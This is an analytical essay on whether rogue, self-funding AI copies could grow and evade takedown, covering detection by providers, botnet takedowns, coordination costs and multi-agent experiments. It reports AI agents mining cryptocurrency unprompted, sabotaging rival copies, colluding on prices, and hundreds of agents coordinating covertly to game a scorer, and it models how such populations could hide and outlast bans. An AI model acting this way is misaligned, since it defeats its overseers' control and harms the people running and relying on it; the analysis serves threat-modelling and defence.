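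Better small models would make such a botnet more capable. If a model one-tenth the size could do the same work, a copy might need only two boxes instead of 15, and the botnet could host a million copies. Those copies would still share the computing power of about 40 H100s.

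## Detection, bans and shutdowns

A working copy keeps earning until it crashes, runs out of money or loses its machine or account because somebody objects to it. People can remove a copy only if they notice it, decide that it's a problem and have the power to act. The takedown rate can determine whether a population of copies grows. The population that earns $2.50 an hour grows if its copies last 30 days on average and stops growing if they last less than 17.

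The 30-day figure is an assumption. Nobody has measured how long a rogue copy would last, because nobody has publicly identified one that supports itself. The nearest evidence comes from cases in which criminals, rival companies and one AI agent used computers or accounts without permission.

### What each party can see

A cloud provider can see how much traffic a customer's machines send, where it goes, how busy the chips are and who pays the bill, but it doesn't normally look at what the customer's programs are doing. This monitoring is best at detecting activities with a recognisable pattern, such as attacks on other computers or cryptocurrency mining.

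*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code, while a team was training it on the platform. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach other parts of the internal network.

The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times, in several training runs. The researchers then found that the times of the alerts matched their records of what the agent had been doing. ROME had diverted some of the GPUs meant for its training to mining and had opened a connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

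The researchers consider the mining a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many actions and is rewarded for successful ones. They don't report how much the mining earned or how long it lasted, and they don't describe ROME spending the proceeds, so the incident covers at most the first step of the loop. The firewall flagged the activity before the team saw anything odd in the training results, but the people in charge of the agent needed several more alerts to work out that it was responsible.

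A provider would probably learn much less from the traffic of a copy that did freelance work, because many other customers also rent GPUs to run models that answer requests all day.

Model developers can see more, because customers send them the text of every request. They can also compare accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly did this to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

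Many of the requests would have looked harmless individually, but Anthropic noticed that hundreds of accounts were sending variations of the same request tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, and Anthropic used technical details of the requests to identify particular researchers at the company. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

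A developer can watch a rogue agent in this way only while the agent uses the developer's API. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't see what the model is doing.

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges see money coming in and going out, but often can't tell what it pays for. They can freeze an account, and the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze the coins in a particular wallet. That could stop an AI copy from paying for the compute it rents, even if nobody knew where it was running.

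Police can demand records from all these companies and combine them. Britain's National Crime Agency looked at the accounts of the criminals behind Emotet, a large botnet, and found that over two years they had moved $10.5 million through a single virtual currency platform and spent almost $500,000 on servers and other infrastructure, according to Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021).

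The infrastructure therefore cost less than 5 per cent of the money investigators could see on that one platform. A copy in the base example spends 80 per cent of its earnings on compute. To make the same profit as Emotet, a rogue population would have to pay computer companies far more than Emotet did, which would give investigators more to find.

### Stolen access

A theft at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how much computing an unauthorised user can consume before anyone notices. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models on METR's account. A researcher had left the key on a personal server that a software fault had exposed to the internet. Over three weeks, the attackers used credits worth about $600,000.

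That is about $1,190 an hour. At the base example's $2 an hour per copy, it would keep almost 600 copies running for the whole three weeks.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its own tests use enormous amounts of text and often produce strange error messages, so staff were used to both. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone when the account was hitting its rate limits. The developer had also given METR free credits, so no large bill arrived, and it offered no way to set a spending limit on the key, so nothing cut the attackers off.

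Once METR realised that the extra usage didn't come from one of its tests, it traced the source, shut down the server and replaced the key. It has since added spending alerts where it can. In May, METR received a tip-off that other hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. It then switched off nearly all its public services while it investigated.

A paying customer has a stronger reason to watch its usage. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that after somebody stole an API key from three developers in Mexico, their bill for Google's Gemini models went from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. The thief spent about $1,700 an hour, even faster than METR's attackers.

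An AI that paid for its own compute would have an advantage over both thieves, because no one else would find a strange charge on a bill. The provider would see a paying customer who used a lot of compute.

### Removing many copies at once

Copies usually run the same model and follow the same instructions, and they may share accounts, a wallet or a helper. They are also likely to have similar habits, such as choosing the same type of server or writing to clients in the same style. An investigator who learns to recognise one copy can use these similarities to look for the others.

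The fraudulent accounts at Anthropic show why such links matter. In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running an even larger campaign, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Almost 25,000 accounts allegedly had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

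Those accounts each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which would be normal for a programmer. Anthropic could find the campaign only by connecting the accounts. It sent the letter five days after the campaign's reported end and seven weeks after its start, so Anthropic took at most seven weeks to discover it.

Finding such a network doesn't necessarily end it. The companies in the February case bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller opened another. If its accounts had lasted 30 days on average, it would have needed about 670 new ones a day. By February, Anthropic had also tightened its checks on some kinds of account, and the campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later.

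The base example assumes that copies disappear one at a time and independently. Under that assumption, a population of 1,000 copies that last 30 days on average loses about 33 a day, and the chance of losing 500 in one day is practically zero. But a provider that found a link between the copies could remove 500 in an afternoon.

Suppose that mass bans occasionally remove half the copies, in addition to the ordinary losses. Each ban undoes one doubling, so the population that earns $2.50 an hour loses 26 days of growth. The table shows how the frequency of these bans affects that population.

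| A ban removes half the copies | Population earning $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|
| Never | doubles in 26 days |
| Once a year | doubles in 28 days |
| Every 90 days | doubles in 37 days |
| Every 60 days | doubles in 46 days |
| Every 30 days | doubles in 195 days |
| Every 26 days | returns to the same size after each ban |
| Every 14 days | halves in 30 days |

Halving the population once a year would hardly slow its growth. To stop the growth, somebody would have to find half the copies about every 26 days, even though the survivors might have changed whatever exposed the others. With the two-day start-up delay, the population that earns $20 an hour would recover from each ban in about 27 hours.

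A more thorough ban causes a longer delay. Removing 99 per cent of the copies would set the $2.50 population back by almost six months, but the $20 population by only about a week.

Over the long run, a mass ban every 60 days slows growth about as much as cutting a copy's average life from 30 days to 22. But a mass ban can also wipe out a population that would easily survive scattered losses. If all the copies depend on one wallet or account, and investigators have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding and closing it, the population has a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year, however many copies it has.

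Investigators may also have to choose between acting at once and waiting until they find more copies. Suppose they could remove half of a population of 1,000 today, or 90 per cent of it in 26 days. The $2.50 population would double in that time, so acting now would leave 1,000 copies on day 26, while waiting would let the population reach 2,000 before they cut it to 200. Waiting would be a serious mistake against the $20 population, which could double 23 times in those 26 days if it could get the chips.

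### What happened to botnets

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. Police did not act against it until January 2021, after a two-year investigation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021).

Authorities in eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of the Emotet malware's network of several hundred servers and shut it down from the inside, as Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes. They also redirected victims' computers to police-controlled servers. In April 2021 they used this control to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines.

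Emotet was back by November. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new versions of it on computers that TrickBot had already infected, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). The new network still seemed fairly small, and researchers who had tracked the old one had not yet seen the new one send spam.

TrickBot itself had survived a similar attack. In October 2020, several companies together took down 94 per cent of its most important servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), of the security company Check Point, counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the following 11 months. The $2.50 population would recover in about three and a half months if a ban removed 94 per cent of its copies.

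Both botnets had operators who could rebuild them. A rogue population might have no human operators, but one surviving copy with enough money could start it again. If the population ran an open-weight model, a ban could take away its machines, accounts and savings but could not delete every copy of the model's files. Anyone could still download the model and start a new population, perhaps with a copy of the old one's instructions.

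Removing a program from infected devices can work quite well, though. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this with a European internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, a program that hijacks equipment such as cameras and routers. They randomly divided 123 customers into three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, blocking most of their internet access and showing them instructions for removing the infection. It sent the second group only an email and told the third nothing for two weeks.

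| What the provider did | Clean after 14 days | Median time to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and instructions | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 74% | 66 hours |

The emails had no detectable effect. Many devices recovered without help, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai, but quarantine still cut the median recovery time by 60 per cent. If providers could shorten the life of AI copies by the same proportion, from 30 days to about 12, *ρ* would fall from 1.8 to 0.7 for the population that earns $2.50, which would then shrink. For the population that earns $20, *ρ* would fall from 65 to about 26.

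Few of the devices were reinfected. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only 5 per cent were reinfected within five months. This surprised the researchers, because Mirai reinfected vulnerable devices in their laboratory within minutes, and they could not satisfactorily explain the difference.

The bigger weakness was detection. The provider relied on reports from the non-profit Shadowserver, which on a typical day detected only about a tenth of the infected customers that the researchers could see. If quarantine reached only a tenth of infected customers, the share of all infected customers who were clean after two weeks would rise from 74 per cent to about 76 per cent.

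Çetin and colleagues also doubted that many providers would adopt quarantine, because providers have little incentive. A provider has to pay staff to deal with annoyed customers, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom the hijacked devices would have attacked. A cloud company would have even less reason to remove a well-behaved AI, since it would lose a paying customer.

### Hiding while growing

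Sceptics of the loop argue that a rogue AI population can't grow large enough to matter and stay hidden. While it is small, it can do little harm. As it grows, it has to spend more money, open more accounts and deal with more people, until it attracts the same attention as a large criminal organisation. Extra copies can do more work, but each one also raises the chance of detection.

Spending on compute would grow quickly. At $2 an hour per copy, running 1,000 copies for about ten days would cost as much as the Emotet group spent on infrastructure in two years. Running Ånestrand's 100,000 copies would cost $144 million a month.

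The number of accounts would grow too. Suppose each account runs five copies, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance each month that somebody at the provider examines it closely.

| Copies | Accounts | Compute bill per month | Chance that somebody examines at least one account in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | $14,400 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 200 | $1.4 million | 18% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | $14 million | 86% |
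| 100,000 | 20,000 | $144 million | almost certain |

The sceptics' argument is much stronger against slow growth. On these assumptions, the population that earns $2.50 would take about 260 days to grow from 10 copies to 10,000, and would have an 8 per cent chance of getting there before somebody examined one of its accounts. The population that earns $20 would take 11 days and have a 90 per cent chance, although opening 2,000 accounts that quickly might look suspicious.

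Somebody who examined an account might also find nothing wrong. In the 2024 discussion of Segerie's test, one participant said he knew of no law against an AI operating by itself, as long as it broke no other laws. He thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that people would hunt down all such AIs, and a real possibility that they would tolerate the ones that caused no obvious harm. Even without such a law, a provider can close an account when a customer breaks its terms, for example by giving a false name, but it needs some reason to check.

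Ordinary AI agents make a self-funding one harder to find, because customers that behave like programs are no longer unusual. An agent made of a few text files is especially hard to spot, because its hosting company sees a small web application that calls a model running elsewhere.

Even a good detector would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million lawful accounts run by agents and 200 that belong to a rogue population. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 180 rogue accounts and 10,000 lawful ones. Staff would have to examine more than 50 accounts for each rogue one they found. If the provider instead closed every flagged account automatically, it would cut off thousands of paying customers. It could detect rogue accounts much more accurately if it already had one confirmed copy to compare other accounts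 with.

The information is also scattered. A cloud provider might see a few modest accounts, a bank might see a few transfers, and a client might see some finished work. Anthropic shares technical signs of account fraud with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, which helps when everyone agrees that the activity is harmful. If an AI has harmed no one, it isn't clear who would combine the information.

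*Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, a forum post, asks which government agency has the job. It reports surprisingly little discussion of practical questions, such as the legal position if a rogue AI were running on Amazon's servers. The best guess was a cybercrime unit in the US Department of Defense. The post describes UK AISI as the most alert to the problem but poorly equipped to pursue an AI across borders. One reply suggested that an AI earning money lawfully, through freelance work or a software business, would be much harder to detect than a criminal one.

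The post recommends that the responsible agency rehearse a shutdown, with people helping to play the AI for now. Timing how long the copies stayed online would also give the agency a first estimate of the takedown rate.

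## The cost of coordinating many copies

The arithmetic so far assumes that two copies earn twice as much as one. This is roughly right if each copy has its own job. A hundred copies that each translate documents for a different client hardly need to coordinate. But if they build one piece of software together, they have to divide up the work, keep track of each other's changes, fit the parts together and check that the result works.

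Mistakes also do more damage in a joint project. Suppose each copy makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of its jobs. If 100 copies each do one job for a different client, on average one client gets faulty work. If the same copies each make one part of a product that needs every part to work, the product fails 63 per cent of the time unless somebody finds the mistakes first.

Independent jobs need a little coordination too, because identical copies tend to make similar choices. Suppose ten copies each apply for one of 100 advertised jobs. If they chose at random, they would usually apply for nine or ten different jobs. If they all preferred the same five, they would usually apply for only four or five, and on average more than half of the applications would be wasted. A simple shared list of the jobs that copies have already applied for would solve this problem.

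### Amdahl's law and Gunther's law

Engineers had a similar problem when they tried to speed up programs by running them on more processors. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that each added processor helps less than the one before if part of a job has to be done one step at a time.

Suppose a job takes one copy an hour, and σ is the share of that hour that the copies can't divide, perhaps because they have to take turns using a shared file. The rest splits evenly among *n* copies, so the job takes σ + (1 − σ)/*n* hours. In the same time, the team does the work of

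*n*/(1 + σ(*n* − 1))

copies that never have to wait. If σ is 0.02, ten copies do the work of about 8.5, and a thousand do the work of 48. No team could do the work of more than 50, because 2 per cent of the job takes just as long however many copies there are.

Under Amdahl's law, an extra copy always helps at least slightly. In the 1990s Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, added a term for the work that team members create for each other. When one copy changes something, the others may have to learn about the change and adjust. Each copy has *n* − 1 others to keep up with, so this burden grows roughly with the square of the team's size. In Gunther's scalability law, *n* copies do the work of

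*n*/(1 + σ(*n* − 1) + κ*n*(*n* − 1))

where σ measures waiting for shared resources and κ measures the cost of keeping the copies consistent. Output is highest at about √((1 − σ)/κ) copies and falls after that.

The table uses illustrative values of 0.02 for σ and 0.0001 for κ. The last two columns show each copy's equal share of the team's income if a copy working alone would earn $2.50 or $20 an hour.

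| Copies in the team | Work done under Amdahl's law | Work done under Gunther's law | Hourly earnings per copy ($2.50 alone) | Hourly earnings per copy ($20 alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $2.50 | $20.00 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | $2.31 | $18.48 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 | $2.10 | $16.82 |
| 50 | 25 | 22 | $1.12 | $8.99 |
| 99 | 33 | 25 | $0.64 | $5.09 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 | $0.28 | $2.23 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 8 | $0.02 | $0.17 |

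Output peaks at about 99 copies, which together do the work of about 25. Expanding a team from 50 copies to 100 doubles its cost but adds only 12 per cent to its output, and expanding it again to 200 reduces output by 11 per cent. A team of 1,000 copies does slightly less work than a team of ten.

Teamwork therefore has the same effect on the loop as a fall in earnings. In the base example, each copy must earn $2.28 an hour for the population to grow, so copies that earn $2.50 an hour working alone could work in teams of at most five. If they earned $20 an hour alone, the teams could have almost 200 copies.

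But these are limits on the size of one project, and a population can work on many projects at once. With the same σ and κ, a thousand copies in a single team do the work of 8 independent copies, but in 100 teams of ten they do the work of about 840. A population would have little reason to form large teams unless a client needed something that a small team couldn't make, or would pay extra to get it quickly. To cover its running costs, a team of 99 would have to charge about four times as much as a single copy for the same work.

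Better organisation can lower κ. A team of 1,000 copies has 499,500 pairs, too many to keep consistent. If the copies all report to one of them as leader, there are only 999 links, but they may then have to queue for the leader's attention, which raises σ.

### Tests with small teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks. It tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, using the same tools and instructions each time. Each team got about the same total computation as a single agent, so the experiment shows whether splitting a fixed amount of computation among several agents helps.

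On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the effect depended heavily on the task. The ranges below cover four ways of organising a team.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | −19% to +2% |
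| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Financial questions are easy to divide because one agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news. But in the planning game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. One team split this work among three agents, with one researching the recipe, another checking the inventory and a third doing the crafting, although only the third agent was necessary.

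Teams were also less likely to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This finding held up best under alternative statistical checks. It matters for the loop because an agent that can earn enough alone to cover its costs probably succeeds at most of the jobs it takes.

Because of the extra communication, teams with a coordinator took 3.8 times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response) as single agents, but their overall success rate was almost the same (46.3 per cent against 46.6). According to a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3. But most of their teams had no more than four agents and the largest had nine, so the formula may not hold for hundreds. They also used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models coordinate better.

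Teams look more useful if they can use more compute than a single agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among several helpers, which search at the same time. On the company's own research test, this system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent. For example, it could list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched too slowly and failed.

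Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If the same ratio applied to the research test, the team used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent to do about twice as well, getting roughly half as much from each token. In a separate analysis of a web-search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in results. The teams' advantage may therefore come mostly from reading and thinking more.

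Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system wasted some of their compute. They started 50 helper agents for simple questions, and helpers with vague instructions repeated each other's searches. Anthropic thought most programming tasks were a poor fit for teams of agents at the time because the parts of each task depended too much on one another.

A team of AI models can cost less to run if they are not all copies of one model. In tests by Anthropic, Fable 5 planned the work and delegated it to copies of the cheaper Sonnet 5. On a web-search test, this achieved 96 per cent of Fable 5's performance at 46 per cent of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. A rogue model could similarly delegate work to a smaller open-weight model, but those helpers would not be copies of itself.

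*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies teams of AI agents that build applications. Its title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, while total use kept rising as teams grew. A larger team might still be worth the extra tokens if it finished sooner or built something better.

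### Teams of a thousand agents

Much larger teams have succeeded at some very hard projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an intermediate case, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The 100,000-line compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. The agents worked without active human intervention, but the project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000 in API fees, or about $10 a session.

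The most detailed account of a very large team concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days using Prove2Me, a platform that keeps mathematical statements in a single tree and tracks how they depend on each other. This lets people and agents work on different branches at the same time, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group whose members helped build the platform.

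Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents did it again without Prove2Me, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. They finished in 28.7 hours. A report in Russian, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), explains how the agents organised themselves.

Anthropic made one agent the leader and the other 999 its helpers, but left them to work out how to cooperate. In the first ten minutes, the leader set up a shared database for assigning jobs, posting plans and notes, and recording finished work. It then split the helpers into 60 groups of 16 or 17 and gave each group one of the 60 statements to prove.

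After about half an hour, the team had proved three statements. The leader postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. Later, helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and started on them without waiting for the leader. About 750 agents worked on the hardest statement, which they broke into 2,418 smaller problems.

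The second team was far larger than the 99 copies at which output peaks in the illustrative example, so its σ and κ must have been much lower, at least for this kind of work. But it was probably less efficient per agent than the first team. If the first team had 50 agents, the second had 20 times as many and finished about nine times as fast. This comparison is rough because the second team used a newer model, started with 47 results from the first team's proof, and wrote only a third as many tokens.

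That was about 2 billion tokens. They would cost about $80,000 at the list price for Fable 5.2's output, which TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* gives as $40 per million tokens. That is a little under $3 per agent per hour, not counting the cost of the text the agents read. TechRadar also reports that more than 1,000 agents spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing code for an Anthropic engineer, and produced a working prototype of an operating system.

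Axiom Math, a start-up that uses AI to check mathematics, has had similar success with human direction. Its agents have translated the Stacks Project, a mathematics reference of more than 7,600 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that staff gave the agents a loose hierarchy and that the agents found many of their own tasks within it. One of Axiom's Lean experts also taught them what good work looked like.

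These teams had a lot of help. People chose the goals and paid the bills, and the mathematical teams worked from proofs that people had already found. The thousand agents also had their own virtual machines and a shared store for their code. Above all, agents didn't have to trust each other's work, because Lean could check whether each agent's part was correct, and most paid work has no such test.

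Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. Every team had a shared forum and code store, but all the games were bad. They did not run at a speed suited to people, and their controls were hard to understand. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

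Copies of older models struggled even to combine their code. A team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared program but settled only a few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents got most of their changes accepted while working on shared files.

### Whether copies share aims

A copy's aims depend on its instructions as well as its weights. Copies of one model can therefore treat each other as enemies if their instructions are incompatible, even though their identical weights might be expected to give them the same aims and help them cooperate more easily than people do.

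Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes Mythos 5 agents killing rival agents' processes in a shared workspace. In a related experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, but told each to use a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed.

All the models tested soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other out of the computer, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. After one such fight, a copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background).

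The outcome depended on the model. Each model went through 120 trials. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, although in some of these one copy had first locked out the others. In several trials, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to test which language ran fastest and let the winner keep the program. One copy tried to choose a test that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

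The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests the opposite. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the agents involved and had meant to keep them apart. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

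Many of these agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they shared an interest in tricking the scoring program. One agent became a leading organiser and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others passed parts of their work to more agents, and the group developed signals for claiming a job or telling another agent to stop. They still duplicated work and sometimes got into conflicts.

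Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but might show the others how the scoring worked. Recruiters looked for agents with little to lose and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. METR thinks the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

The agents on the message board had the same goal, whereas the three copies rewriting the program could not all succeed. A rogue population might be in either position. If its copies pay into a shared wallet and are instructed to grow the whole population, a copy gains by helping the others. If each copy has its own wallet and stops running when the money is gone, it competes with the others for work and compute. Copies that different people launched would also have different instructions, even if they all ran the same open-weight model.

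The Hugging Face attack gives little support to the hope that one copy might inform on the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

Even copies with the same goal may fail to share what they know. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions such as whom to hire, and gave each agent some facts that the others lacked. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

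### Coordinating in secret

The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could list every job and finished result in one database because they had nothing to hide. If a rogue population kept such a database, an investigator who found it could learn about many copies at once. The messages on the agents' board in July let METR work out when projects began, who organised them and which agents took part.

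Copies could reveal less by working in small groups that have no information about each other. But the groups then couldn't share useful notes, pool their savings, avoid applying for the same jobs, or take on a project that needed more agents than one group had. Staying hidden this way would therefore mean giving up many of the advantages of running many copies.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Within hours, the agents in July had worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved a task was complete. But they thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes, and hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the codes alone would have been enough.

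A second opinion from another copy is less useful if both copies think alike. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they all kept trying as fast as they could. In one run, agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

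Something similar could happen if many copies looked for work on the same website. Each copy might sensibly decide to check for new jobs more often, but together they could overload the site or make its operators suspicious. They would also spend money on applications that mostly competed with each other.

When copies sell to the same customers, they may avoid undercutting each other. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they used a public list of prices to match each other to the penny. Avoiding price competition would help a population of copies only while it had no outside competitors, because other companies could charge less.

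### Which earnings coordination limits

Coordination is unlikely to limit earnings from large numbers of small, separate jobs. Security research is a good example, because many companies pay rewards to people who find flaws in their software. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for flaws in 15 open-source programs. The copies of Mythos Preview used 27 million tokens to find 266 flaws, and were still finding new ones at a roughly steady rate.

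Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, but their instructions limited them to the main parts of each program. If we count only flaws in those parts, the two methods found about the same number per token. A population doing this kind of work could therefore add copies without losing much efficiency, as long as there were enough flaws to find and enough companies willing to pay for them. Simple freelance tasks, customer support and fraud are similar, because a separate copy can handle each client or victim.

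Copies would find it harder to earn money from a large product, such as a complex game or a company's main software. The parts depend on each other, and it may take people to judge whether the result is good. A large team can do such work, but a copy with a thin margin would lose that margin if it spent much of its time on coordination. At the illustrative rates, copies that earn $2.50 alone would earn only $2.10 each in a team of ten, too little for the population to grow. Copies that earn $20 alone would still earn $16.82 each.

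Some work hardly benefits from extra copies. If every step depends on the result of the last, as in the planning game, a second copy mostly has to wait for the first. A population could still do many such jobs at once, with one copy on each, but it wouldn't finish any of them sooner than a single copy working on that job alone.
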